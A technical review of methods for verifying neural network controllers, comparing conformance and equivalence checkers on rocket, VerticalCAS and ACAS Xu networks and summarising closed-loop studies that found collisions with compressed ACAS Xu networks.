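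Other problems in network verification also require checking several runs together. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies a similar idea, called self-composition, to pairs of inputs to a single network, which lets it reuse existing reachability methods. The amount of computation depends on how the verifier encodes the runs. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* notes that an exact encoding with integer variables can need one variable per ReLU per run, and that solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. Treating each run separately takes much less computation, but it discards the relation between the inputs. Conformance checking needs that relation because the allowed difference in commands depends on how far apart the two states are.

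A proof about the feedback loop only needs to cover pairs of states that are closer together than the safety margin. Both rockets start from the same state, and the transfer argument fails once the bound on their distance reaches that margin. If the margin is 10, checking pairs less than 10 apart is enough. Habeeb and colleagues checked every pair in the full box, where the states can be up to 100 apart.

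### What the checks found

The five rocket controllers have between two and six hidden layers, starting with 500 neurons and narrowing towards the output. Each was trained for 100 epochs. Habeeb and colleagues checked all ten pairs of networks for heights from 0 to 60 and speeds from 0 to 40. They tried several values of L and epsilon, including L = 1 with epsilon = 0.5. They used a computer with an Intel Core i5-10210U laptop processor and 8 GB of memory.

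Some combinations of L and epsilon were conformant and others were not. When a combination was not conformant, nnenum usually found a violation within seconds. Proofs of conformance took longer, and their running time changed little with L and epsilon. Proofs take longer because they have to cover every pair of states, whereas a single violating pair is enough to disprove conformance. The order of the search also helps in finding violations. Bak and colleagues found that following one part of the set all the way to the output before starting on the next solved about 120 of 180 aircraft benchmarks within ten minutes each, compared with about 90 when working through all parts layer by layer. The gain came mainly from benchmarks that contained a violation.

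In a second test, Habeeb and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of equal width, using 5, 10, 50, 100 or 500 neurons per layer. With L fixed at 1, proofs took longer as the merged network grew, while violations were quick to find at every size.

Thousands of neurons allow so many combinations of signs that it is surprising any proof for the large controllers finished on such a machine. Either the trained controllers are nearly linear over most of the box, or epsilon was so large that the over-approximation was enough for most of the proof. The running times alone do not show which explanation is right, and only the first would make stricter checks on the same controllers easy.

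In the third test, Habeeb and colleagues compared their small hand-built network, which has four layers of two nodes, with four copies, shifting the weights and biases of each copy by a different amount. With L = 1 and inputs between 0 and 10, the epsilon needed for conformance rose sharply as the shift grew.

The result suggests that retraining, which can change every weight, may require a large epsilon even when the controller's behaviour hardly changes. But fixing L at 1 makes the result harder to interpret. If the original network has a slope of more than 1 over a long enough range, epsilon has to cover the excess even when the copy is identical. For example, a network whose output is 3 times a single input between 0 and 10 needs an epsilon of 20 to be conformant with itself at L = 1. To separate the effect of the perturbation, one would have to subtract the epsilon that the original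 needs when compared with itself.

### Whether epsilon = 2 is small

Habeeb and colleagues use L = 1 and epsilon = 2 for the growth bound. With these values, any two controllers whose thrust always stays between 0 and 2 pass the check, whatever they have learned, including the pair with constant thrusts of 0 and 2. Whether we can learn anything about the controllers from the check therefore depends on the range of thrust they can command, which the paper does not give.

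A range this narrow is quite possible. The rocket needs a steady thrust of about 0.13 to land, and a constant thrust of 1 would stop it within 400 steps, after a descent of 8 units, so a designer would have little reason to allow more than 2. But the plant model allows a network to command a thrust of 50 somewhere in the box, and if one does, the check excludes some real disagreements.

A failed check, reported as "sat", means that two commands differ by at least epsilon for some pair of states, so the two controllers' thrusts together span at least epsilon. A failure at epsilon = 0.5, for example, shows that the thrusts span at least 0.5, but not whether they span 2.

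Four ordinary queries per pair would give a direct answer by finding the highest and lowest thrust that each controller can command in the box. If every thrust of one controller is within 2 of every thrust of the other, the result for epsilon = 2 follows immediately, without the merged network. Reporting these ranges alongside epsilon would show how much of the possible disagreement a conformance proof rules out.

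Even with a wide thrust range, L = 1 and epsilon = 2 do little to limit how steeply a controller reacts. For states 0.01 apart, the two commands may differ by up to 2.01, so a controller whose thrust jumps by almost 2 within that distance can still pass.

### A cheaper route through the slope

Conformance also follows from two separate checks, neither of which requires merging the controllers over pairs of states. The first is epsilon-equivalence, which concerns equal inputs. The second is a limit on the slope of one controller, known as a Lipschitz constant: a number L such that the command never changes by more than L times the change in state. If K₁ has this property, then

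‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖K₁(x₁) − K₁(x₂)‖ + ‖K₁(x₂) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖ + epsilon.

The first step is to add and subtract K₁(x₂), the original controller's command at the replacement's state, in the difference between the two commands. The original controller's slope then limits how much its command changes between the two states, and epsilon-equivalence limits how much the two controllers' commands differ at the replacement's state.

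For the rocket, each check covers two inputs instead of four. Only one controller needs a slope limit, so engineers can compute it once for the original and reuse it for every later replacement. For the plain vat controllers, the slope is 0.5 and the largest difference on equal inputs is 0.1, so the two checks give the same L and epsilon as the merged network.

Its weakness is the slope limit L. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a limit quickly but ignores cancellation between neurons. For example, ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x) has a slope of 0.5 for positive x, but when a network computes it with two neurons, the product of norms is 2 × 1 = 2. The excess can multiply from layer to layer, and because L enters the growth factor, a loose value makes the state bound useless sooner. Methods that examine the network's linear pieces give tighter values but take more work.

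Even the exact slope can be much larger than conformance requires. Suppose the original controller's command is 0 for readings up to 5, rises to 0.1 between 5 and 5.01, and stays there. The replacement's command is the same up to a reading of 7, then rises to 0.2 at 8 and stays there. On equal inputs, the two commands differ by at most 0.1. Both have a slope of 10 between 5 and 5.01, so the separate checks give L = 10 and epsilon = 0.1.

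Checking the merged network can prove a far smaller L with the same epsilon. The steep rise changes the command by only 0.1, which is within epsilon. The commands differ most, by 0.2, when the original's reading is 5 and the replacement's is 8. Those readings are 3 apart, so L = 0.034 is enough. On the vat's plant, this lowers the growth factor from 11.2 to 1.234.

Using the merged network can improve only L. Setting the two states equal in the conformance condition shows that this check cannot prove an epsilon smaller than the largest difference between the two networks' outputs on equal inputs. It therefore makes sense to start with the two checks that need less computation, and to use the merged network if the slope is the obstacle.

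### Merging the loops as well

*BernBRS* (2026) also uses copy neurons, in this case to merge several steps of a feedback loop into one network. Each hidden layer contains the controller's neurons and copy neurons that hold the plant's state. The plant must be affine, meaning that its next state is a linear function of state and command plus a constant. The controllers are Bernstein networks, which use polynomials in place of ReLUs. The merged network equals the loop on the chosen input box, so a certificate for one holds for the other.

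The rocket's plant is linear, so the same idea could apply to two rockets. One would merge k steps of both loops, give them the same starting state and attach difference neurons to the two final states. The output would be the gap between the rockets after k steps, which is the quantity needed to transfer a safety proof. This would avoid L and keep the sign of the controllers' reactions. The growth bound becomes very large because it drops that sign. The input would also shrink back to a single height and speed.

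The number of neurons is the obstacle. Each step adds another copy of both controllers. The two smallest have at least 2,100 neurons together, so a full descent of 1,500 steps would need more than three million. Even ten steps would need about 21,000, several times more than any merged pair of rocket controllers in the conformance checks.

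## Pairs of collision-avoidance networks: what the tools can prove

Habeeb and colleagues checked their rocket controllers with one tool, nnenum, which searched for violations in a merged network. Aircraft collision-avoidance networks allow a broader test of such tools, because several research groups have run competing verifiers on the same public networks. These networks output a score for each manoeuvre instead of a command, and the aircraft follows the manoeuvre with the best score. Proving that two networks' scores are close is therefore not enough to prove that the aircraft will behave alike.

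### Two families of networks

ACAS Xu recommends turns and VerticalCAS recommends climbs and descents. Each has several networks because the system switches between them during an encounter, depending on its last advisory.

| | ACAS Xu | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 45 | 9 |
| Inputs | 5: distance, two angles, two speeds | 3: relative altitude, own climb rate, time until the aircraft are horizontally close |
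| Hidden layers | 6 of 50 neurons | 5 of 20 neurons |
| Outputs | 5 scores: no turn, or a weak or strong turn left or right | 9 scores for climb and descent advisories |
| One network for each | previous advisory and time until the aircraft are vertically close | previous advisory |

ACAS Xu selects the advisory with the lowest score. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for example, tests a property that forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" in certain situations, and counts a violation whenever that advisory has the lowest score.

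Two networks from one family can give different advice by design. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) lists properties proved for quantised ACAS Xu networks when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Network 2,6 advises a weak left turn and network 3,6 a weak right turn. The first number stands for the previous advisory (2 for weak left, 3 for weak right), so each network advises the aircraft to continue the turn it has already begun.

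### How alpha-beta-CROWN computes bounds

nnenum pushes a set of inputs forward through the layers. alpha-beta-CROWN starts from the output and works backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons, then replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line above or below its graph. This leaves a linear function of the previous layer, and the tool repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. The largest and smallest values of a linear function on a box are easy to compute.

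*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) uses a pair of one-neuron networks small enough to follow by hand. For x between −1 and 1, the original computes ReLU(2.1·x) and the replacement computes ReLU(2·x). The true difference between their outputs is zero for negative x and 0.1·x for positive x, so it never exceeds 0.1.

To find an upper bound on the difference, alpha-beta-CROWN needs a line above the first ReLU and a line below the second:

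ReLU(2.1·x) ≤ 1.05·x + 1.05

ReLU(2·x) ≥ a·2·x, for any slope a between 0 and 1.

The difference is therefore at most 1.05 + (1.05 − 2a)·x. This can reach 2.1 with a = 0 and 2 with a = 1. With a = 0.525, the x cancels and the bound is 1.05. The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to these slopes, which the tool improves by gradient descent. Optimising the slope for the lower bound in the same way gives −1.

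If the bounds are still too loose, the tool uses branch and bound: it splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again where the proof fails. It can split by the sign of a neuron's sum, for example. In the case where 2.1·x is negative, the first network outputs zero and the difference is −ReLU(2·x), which is at least −x − 1. Over the whole range, this expression falls to −2 at x = 1, which is outside this case. The tool therefore adds a term beta·x with beta ≥ 0. Since x is never positive in this case, this term can only lower the expression, so the bound remains valid. With beta = 1, the expression becomes −1 for every x. The tool optimises the betas together with the slopes.

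The true difference in this case is zero, so a bound of −1 is still loose. The tool has to split on the second network's neuron too, even though both neurons switch at the same input. For networks with few inputs, it can split the input box instead, which here fixes the state of both neurons at once. Bounding a case is mostly matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases in parallel.

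### What a merged network loses

The bound of 1.05 is ten times the true maximum because the tool encloses each half of the merged network separately. It combines a high estimate for the first neuron with a low estimate for the second, although the two rise almost together. If both neurons were known to be positive, the tool would subtract 2·x from 2.1·x and get exactly 0.1·x. The terms fail to cancel only at neurons whose sign is undecided, but a deep network can have many of them.

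Paulsen and colleagues showed how serious this can be by merging a network with an identical copy of itself, so that the difference between the outputs was zero for every input. One verifier, ReluVal, ran for several hours without proving that the difference was small. Another, DeepPoly, could not prove it however long it ran, because it does not split the problem into smaller parts. The researchers also rounded the weights of a small two-input network to whole numbers. When they analysed the original and rounded versions separately, ReluVal bounded the difference between −25.76 and 22.93. Merging the two versions narrowed the range only to between −21.36 and 19.13.

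### Carrying the difference through both networks

ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and computes bounds on their difference, layer by layer. For the networks with rounded weights, its first pass gave bounds of −0.53 and 6.81. It also proved the two identical networks equivalent in less than a second.

Suppose a layer of the original has weights W₁ and biases b₁, and the same layer of the replacement has W₂ and b₂. The difference between their weighted sums is

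W₁·(difference so far) + (W₁ − W₂)·(replacement's values) + (b₁ − b₂).

The second term is small when the weights are similar, even if the values are large. If the two sums differ by d before the ReLU, the outputs differ by some amount between 0 and d, because the ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference. For the one-neuron pair, d = 0.1·x, which proves without any splitting that the output difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

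| Method | Bounds on ReLU(2.1·x) − ReLU(2·x) |
|---|---|
| Subtract the two output ranges | −2 to 2.1 |
| Linear bounds with optimised slopes | −1 to 1.05 |
| Carry the difference | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| True range | 0 to 0.1 |

ReluDiff often has to replace a formula with a numerical range when a neuron is undecided. Its successor, NeuroDiff, uses linear bounds on the difference instead. VeryDiff, by Teuber and colleagues, uses zonotopes, which also record how the difference depends on the input. For the one-neuron pair, its result is 0.05·x plus or minus 0.05. Each neuron in a pair can be positive, negative or undecided, and VeryDiff needs a new approximation of the difference in only three of the nine combinations.

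These tools assume that both networks receive equal inputs, so they start with a difference of zero. In a feedback loop, the inputs are sure to be equal only at the first step. But the layer formula works with any starting difference, so the same idea could prove (L, epsilon)-conformance. For the vat's controllers, the weighted sums differ by 0.5·(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. The output difference lies between zero and that value, which gives L = 0.5 and epsilon = 0.1 without the cut that the merged network needed even for this small example. If both readings are above 0.2, both neurons are on and the output difference equals that value exactly, including its sign. A proof about the loop could then use the true factor of 1.2 − 0.5 instead of 1.2 + 0.5.

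### The comparison on ACAS Xu

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on 306 queries covering all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each query paired a network with a copy that had 5 to 30 per cent of its neurons removed. The tools had to determine whether every score stayed within 0.05 of the original for all inputs in a box from the standard ACAS Xu safety properties. The researchers left out queries that already failed at the centre of the box. Each tool had two minutes per query on a single processor thread.

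| Tool | Proved | Violation found | Median speedup of VeryDiff on queries both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | |
| VeryDiff without difference tracking | 149 | 152 | 0.8 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, merged network | 121 | 150 | 15.4 |
| Marabou, merged network | 110 | 109 | 141 |
| NNEquiv, star sets as in nnenum | 37 | 142 | 37 |
| MILPEquiv, integer programming | 16 | 3 | 7,225 |

VeryDiff decided all but three queries, while alpha-beta-CROWN left 35 undecided. NNEquiv, which runs the two networks one after the other instead of merging them, found most of the violations but few proofs.

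Difference tracking contributed almost nothing here. Without it (second row), VeryDiff proved one query fewer and was usually slightly faster, so its lead over alpha-beta-CROWN must come from other parts of the tool or from the test conditions. Tracking probably helped so little because ACAS Xu has only five inputs. VeryDiff halves the input box whenever a proof fails, and after enough halvings most neurons have a fixed sign. Subtracting the two networks' outputs then works well even without tracking.

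Networks that read handwritten digits have 784 inputs, so splitting one input's range in half changes little, and tracking the difference between the two networks matters far more. VeryDiff proved 352 of 701 queries with tracking and 23 without it, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 175.

A separate study of quantised ACAS Xu networks supports this explanation. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) ran the original and quantised networks separately, subtracted the results, and compared this method with a version of QEBVerif that tracks the difference. On the two smallest input boxes, their method gave error bounds about 70 to 85 per cent narrower on average, although the gain varied with the number of bits. On larger boxes, difference tracking gave tighter bounds.

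NeuroDiff checks only one score per query, so it needed a separate comparison. On 338 single-score ACAS Xu queries, NeuroDiff proved 121 and VeryDiff proved 169. In earlier tests on 842 properties of aircraft, digit and activity-recognition networks, ReluDiff proved 745, while no general tool in the comparison proved more than 413.

### When a general verifier is enough

Habeeb and Prabhakar view merging more favourably in an abstract in the NASA Formal Methods Symposium's *Program for Wednesday, June 5th* (2024). They report comparing general verifiers on transformed networks with specialised equivalence checkers, and say that their approach has benefits. Habeeb adds in a thesis that some general tools are particularly effective for this purpose.

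The ACAS Xu results support part of this claim. Using merged networks, alpha-beta-CROWN proved more than three times as many queries as NNEquiv and over seven times as many as MILPEquiv, both of which were designed to check equivalence. It found nearly as many violations as VeryDiff, and more on the digit networks (110 against 62). Teuber and colleagues suspect that its initial search for counterexamples explains this. They ran alpha-beta-CROWN without a graphics processor, so it could not bound thousands of cases in parallel. With one, it might prove some of the queries it left undecided.

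VeryDiff has the advantage when the replacement is a lightly changed copy of the original and the input box is large. In tests on networks that classify rice grains, tracking made VeryDiff more than 100 times faster in the median when the weights differed by less than 20 in total. The speedup was smaller when the weights differed more and when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two.

The rocket controllers are poorly suited to difference tracking. Habeeb and colleagues trained them separately, so neuron 17 in one has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another. The controllers also have different numbers of layers, while VeryDiff's method assumes that both networks have the same number. Merging the two networks and using a general verifier suits such pairs better.

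Engineers can also check the replacement directly against the original safety property, without proving that it stays close to the original network. *MUC-G4* (2025) does this for compressed versions of all 45 ACAS Xu networks, using parts of the original network's proof to guide the search. In 76.8 per cent of cases, between 95 and 100 per cent of the reusable parts were still valid after compression. Unlike an equivalence check, which needs only the original network as a reference, this approach needs a written safety property.

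### A guarantee for most inputs

An equivalence proof fails if even one input in the box violates the limit. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) relax this requirement by checking whether at least a given share of the inputs, such as 99.99 per cent, keeps the difference within epsilon. Their tool tracks the difference through both networks to find lower and upper bounds that are linear in the input. It then treats the inputs as random and independent and uses Bernstein's inequality to limit how often these bounds can exceed epsilon. The inequality accounts for how much the difference varies, which helps because compression errors usually vary little.

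Their own small example shows that taking the variance into account improves the guarantee but still leaves it well short of what a direct calculation gives. The input x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between the lines 0.09·x − 0.45 and 0.03·x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, guarantees that the difference stays within epsilon = 0.5 for only 13.9 per cent of the inputs. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, guarantees it for 23.6 per cent. The lines themselves guarantee it for about 78 per cent, because the upper line never exceeds 0.43 and the lower line stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than −0.56. A general inequality is still useful because this direct calculation gets harder with more input variables.

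On all 45 ACAS Xu networks, SimCert gave a narrower range of possible probabilities than PROVEN, an earlier method based on Hoeffding's inequality. The advantage was clearest at the smallest epsilon tested, 0.01. On pruned image classifiers, SimCert certified larger input regions at 99.99 per cent than NeuroDiff could certify for every input. With 5 per cent pruning, the radius was 0.372 for SimCert and 0.310 for NeuroDiff. Li and colleagues did not compare SimCert with VeryDiff.

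In a feedback loop, it is hard to convert a share of the input box into a probability of staying safe. The controller's commands determine which states come next, so the states are neither uniformly distributed nor independent. If the bad 0.01 per cent of inputs lies where the loop tends to settle, the aircraft may encounter it on every flight.

### Close scores and different manoeuvres

Two networks can give different advisories even if a proof shows that their scores differ by less than 0.05 on every input. Suppose the original ACAS Xu network scores a strong left turn at 0.00 and "clear of conflict" at 0.02. The system chooses the advisory with the lower score, so the aircraft turns left. If the replacement scores them at 0.03 and 0.00, both changes are within the bound, but the aircraft flies straight on.

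Proving that every score changes by at most epsilon guarantees the same advisory only where the original network's best score leads by more than 2·epsilon, which is 0.1 for the ACAS Xu queries. Where the lead is smaller, one has to prove directly that both networks choose the same option for every input, a property called Top-1 equivalence. A pair of networks can satisfy one of these properties and not the other, as Teuber and colleagues found on the digit networks.

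They also proved that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, like deciding epsilon-equivalence. To see why, suppose there are two options and the higher score wins. For any network f, we can compare a network that always outputs the scores (1, 0) with one that outputs (0, f(x)). The first always chooses option one, and the second chooses option two whenever f(x) is positive, so they are equivalent exactly when f is never positive. Deciding whether that holds is already coNP-complete for a single network.

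(L, epsilon)-conformance is just as hard to check, because a network f and one that always outputs zero are conformant exactly when the output of f never exceeds epsilon in size. So none of these properties is easier to check than the others in the worst case, although the tools can perform very differently on particular pairs.

Difference tracking does not help with Top-1 equivalence. Suppose it shows that option one's lead over option two changes by at most 0.01 between the networks. If we know only that the original's lead is at least zero, the replacement's lead could still be −0.01, which would change the choice. Only a bound that excludes every decrease in the lead would rule this out. In tests on digit networks, VeryDiff proved 1,401 queries with tracking and 1,433 without it on one set, and 885 with it and 895 without it on another. Teuber and colleagues did not run this test on ACAS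 Xu, but their explanation does not depend on the type of network.

They instead propose checking only inputs for which the original is confident. Classifiers often convert their scores to probabilities, and requiring 90 per cent confidence means that the best score must lead every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Tracking the difference between the networks is useful again, because a small difference cannot overturn a large lead. On networks for classifying particle collisions, VeryDiff proved 77 such queries and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 18. For collision avoidance, one could require a minimum lead in the scores themselves. The proof would then leave out exactly those states in which the original's scores for the best two manoeuvres are close.

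A changed advisory may be harmless in those states. ACAS Xu's scores estimate the expected future cost of each option, so when two scores are nearly equal, either manoeuvre will probably do. If the original's scores were exact and the replacement's were always within epsilon of them, the expected cost of each choice would be at most 2·epsilon above that of the best one. Over k decisions, the extra expected cost would be at most 2·epsilon·k, which grows far more slowly than the rocket's bound. But expected cost is an average over many possible encounters, so a small increase does not rule out a collision in a particular one. The original's scores also only approximate a table, and closed-loop analysis has found collisions with compressed ACAS Xu networks.

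A changed advisory also affects the next decision, because the previous advisory determines which network the system uses. Suppose the original loop advises a left turn and the replacement loop a right turn. At the next step the two loops use different networks, whose scores may differ widely even if compression has changed each network very little.

### The eight VerticalCAS pairs

Habeeb and colleagues tested their conformance check on eight pairs of VerticalCAS networks. The tool nnenum decided every pair within a second for the values of L and epsilon they tried. These pairs are much easier to check than the rocket controllers, because two VerticalCAS networks together have only 200 hidden neurons, while the smallest rocket controller alone has 900.

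The paired networks appear to be for different previous advisories, so they are supposed to behave differently. The benchmark provides one network for each of nine previous advisories, and the paper names one pair P_01 and P_02. It does not describe any of these networks as a compressed or retrained version of another. The results show that the check runs quickly on networks of this size, but they do not show that any replacement is close to its original.

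Comparing such networks could still be useful after two loops have given different advisories, since it would bound how far their scores can then differ. But assessing a replacement would first require comparing each of the nine original networks with its own replacement.

The input box for P_01 and P_02 is tiny. Relative altitude runs from −133 to −129 feet, climb rate from −22.5 to −19.5 feet per second, and remaining time from 24.5 to 25.5 seconds. At these climb rates, the altitude relative to an intruder in level flight changes by about 20 feet in a second, five times the height of the box. In the same second, the remaining time drops by the full width of its range. A conformance proof on this box therefore covers at most one decision.

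Distance in this box is also hard to interpret because the check adds feet, feet per second and seconds together. The largest distance between two inputs is therefore 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The check also adds up the changes in all nine scores, so with L = 1, two networks could differ by as much as 8 plus epsilon in total and still pass. If the construction applies a ReLU to the scores, as its formal definition does, it turns every negative score into zero and can hide a difference between two negative scores.

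The 100-step bounds that Habeeb and colleagues computed from this pair are for the rocket plants, so they don't limit how far two aircraft would drift apart. Putting an aircraft's matrices into the formula would not be enough, because the scores affect its motion only through the chosen advisory. If one loop advises a climb of 1,500 feet per minute and the other a descent of 1,500, the target rates differ by 50 feet per second, however close the scores are. If this can happen when both loops are in the same state, epsilon for the commands must be at least 50.

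## ACAS Xu in flight: a compressed table that allowed collisions

The original ACAS Xu controller is a large table, which the networks replace. Bounds on the networks' scores do not limit where an aircraft ends up, so several research groups have analysed the networks together with the aircraft they steer. One analysis found encounters in which the networks steer an aircraft into a near collision. In one of these encounters, the aircraft would have been safe if it had flown straight.

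### The table and its replacement

ACAS Xu's designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for each manoeuvre and assigns costs to bad outcomes. Dynamic programming calculates the expected future cost of each manoeuvre in each state, and the results are stored in a table. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, describes a grid of 120 million points, each with a score for all five advisories. For states between grid points, the system uses the scores at the nearest point.

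At four bytes per score, the table takes up 2.4 gigabytes. Designers reduced it from hundreds of gigabytes by removing points in regions where the scores hardly vary, but it is still too large for many aircraft. A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of working memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). The 45 networks replace the table's 600 million scores with about 600,000 weights and biases, or about 13,300 per network.

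The share of decisions on which a network and the table give the same advisory is one measure of how close they are. Christensen and colleagues cite rates of 95.4 and 95.8 per cent for two later networks. An encounter can involve 60 decisions, so at the lower rate, 94 per cent of such encounters would contain at least one disagreement if disagreements were independent of each other. In practice they are not independent, and the rate does not show whether the disagreements occur where a different turn is harmless.

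The developers also simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, report that the probability of a near mid-air collision in these simulations was about 1 in 10,000. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, described the early results as a dramatic saving in memory "without compromising safety". But such simulations only estimate average risk, and a simulated collision may be due to sensor noise rather than the controller.

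### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the networks prevent every collision under conditions that favour the controller. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship, the aircraft carrying ACAS Xu, also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 degrees per second for a strong one. The sensors make no errors, and the networks issue a new advisory every second. A real system has to handle much harder conditions, so a failure here is serious.

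Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The ownship can fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at up to 1,200.

Bak and Tran round the relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before each network runs, and keep the weights at full precision. Each network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so running it once shows what it advises anywhere in a grid cell, without a layer-by-layer analysis.

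The search starts from the collisions because they take up little space. Four squares of 500 by 500 feet cover the collision circle, whereas the edge of the system's range is about 382,000 feet long and would need more than 700. While the turn rate is fixed, the aircraft's positions and velocity components change linearly. A matrix multiplication therefore gives exactly the set of states one second earlier. The search goes as follows:

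1. Take a set of collision states and assume a last advisory, such as a weak right turn.
2. Calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier if the ownship was turning weakly right.
3. Run the network on every grid cell that overlaps these earlier states, and keep the cells where it advises a weak right turn. Which network was active depends on the advisory before that, so the search tries all five possibilities.
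4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the rounded system cannot reach this collision. If a remaining cell lies beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system allows a collision from a valid start.

The vat illustrates this with a single number. Suppose the controller u = 0.5·x receives x rounded to the centre of a two-degree cell, and the dangerous states are 11 to 12 degrees. To reach them with 7.5 degrees of cooling, the vat must have been between 15.42 and 16.25 degrees a minute earlier. The controller cools by 7.5 degrees only in the cell from 14 to 16, so only the part from 15.42 to 16 remains. With 8.5 degrees of cooling, the range from 16.25 to 17.08 also remains. No other command can bring the vat into the dangerous states in one step. Further steps back lead to hotter states, so a vat that starts between 8 and 10 degrees can never reach the dangerous states.

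A collision in the rounded system may not occur in the real one, so Bak and Tran replay the encounter without rounding, using a starting point from the path they found. If the aircraft still collide, they have a real counterexample; otherwise, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this procedure eventually produces either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real counterexample.

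A counterexample applies to the original networks, but a safety proof covers only the rounded system, so it holds in flight only if the aircraft use the rounding too. The search also checks for collisions only once a second, so the proof doesn't rule out collisions between checks. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second, for example, cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle in half a second and could pass through it undetected.

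### An encounter that the system made worse

Bak and Tran began with a coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This divided the collision states into 1,267,200 parts, one for each combination of 4 squares, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 last advisories and 2 vertical cases. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred without rounding.

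In one of these encounters, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second (78 miles per hour), and an intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (750 miles per hour).

| Time | Advisory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Clear of conflict | 61,462 ft |
| 7 s | First weak right turn | 54,540 ft |
| 54 s | First strong right turn | 7,604 ft |
| 61 s | Strong right turn | 253 ft |

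At the start, the ownship has already crossed the intruder's path and is moving away from it. If the ownship had kept its heading, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart, as calculated from the published starting values. Instead, the networks turn it almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path. The intruder is unusually fast, but its speed is within the networks' training range.

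Such encounters are hard to find by chance. Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations of same-altitude encounters under the same ideal conditions, and about 1 in 88,000 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft were climbing or descending relative to each other, about 1 in 21 million did. The ownship flew no faster than 453 feet per second in any of the simulated same-altitude collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

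Since many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried restricting the ownship to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and refining the grid led to a real near collision at 964. The restriction has little practical use because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises.

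### Whether the compression is to blame

Bak and Tran did not replay these encounters with the table, so we do not know whether it would have avoided the collisions. In one case, the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within 60,760 feet, but the aircraft still collide. A table with the same range might not have prevented this collision either. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

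The networks seem more clearly responsible for another collision. This encounter lasts 159 seconds, and the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The networks receive its bearing as a number between −180 and 180 degrees, so this number jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the aircraft have hardly moved. At the same moment, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the collision. A table can hold the same scores for −180 and 180 degrees, but the structure of the network does not force its scores to match at both ends.

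The networks are also an early prototype, so the collisions do not show that the ACAS Xu tables in current aviation standards are unsafe, or that better-trained networks would fail in the same way.

### Following the loop forwards

Two years earlier, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, analysed the same networks forwards, by enclosing every state the aircraft can reach from a given start. They considered aircraft at the same altitude, with the ownship flying at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The ownship first detects the intruder when it is 8,000 feet away. They divided the circle of that radius into 629 arcs and the intruder's possible headings into 316 ranges, which gives 198,764 starting boxes, and followed each box for up to 20 seconds. The enclosures cover every moment of that period, so the analysis cannot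 miss a collision that happens between two checks.

After 12 days on 24 processor cores, Clavière and colleagues had proved 90.3 per cent of the starting states safe. The rate was only about 75 per cent when the intruder approached from the left or right. The remaining states may be safe too, since the enclosures are over-approximations. They suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller when it encounters an unproved starting state.

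If a set of states allows both a left and a right turn, a forward analysis has to continue with two different networks. Clavière and colleagues therefore store an advisory with each box. To keep the number of boxes from multiplying at every step, they merge nearby boxes with the same advisory until at most five are left. This limits the running time, but a merged box includes states between the original boxes that may never occur.

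Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also pair each set with its advisory, but they use star sets and do not merge the sets. In their example, two advisories are possible at every step. After ten steps, pairing leaves 512 sets, while combining every set with every advisory would produce 781,250. Most of those combinations cannot occur, such as the positions that follow a left turn combined with the network for a right turn. The crude tool for the vat similarly combined high temperatures with weak cooling.

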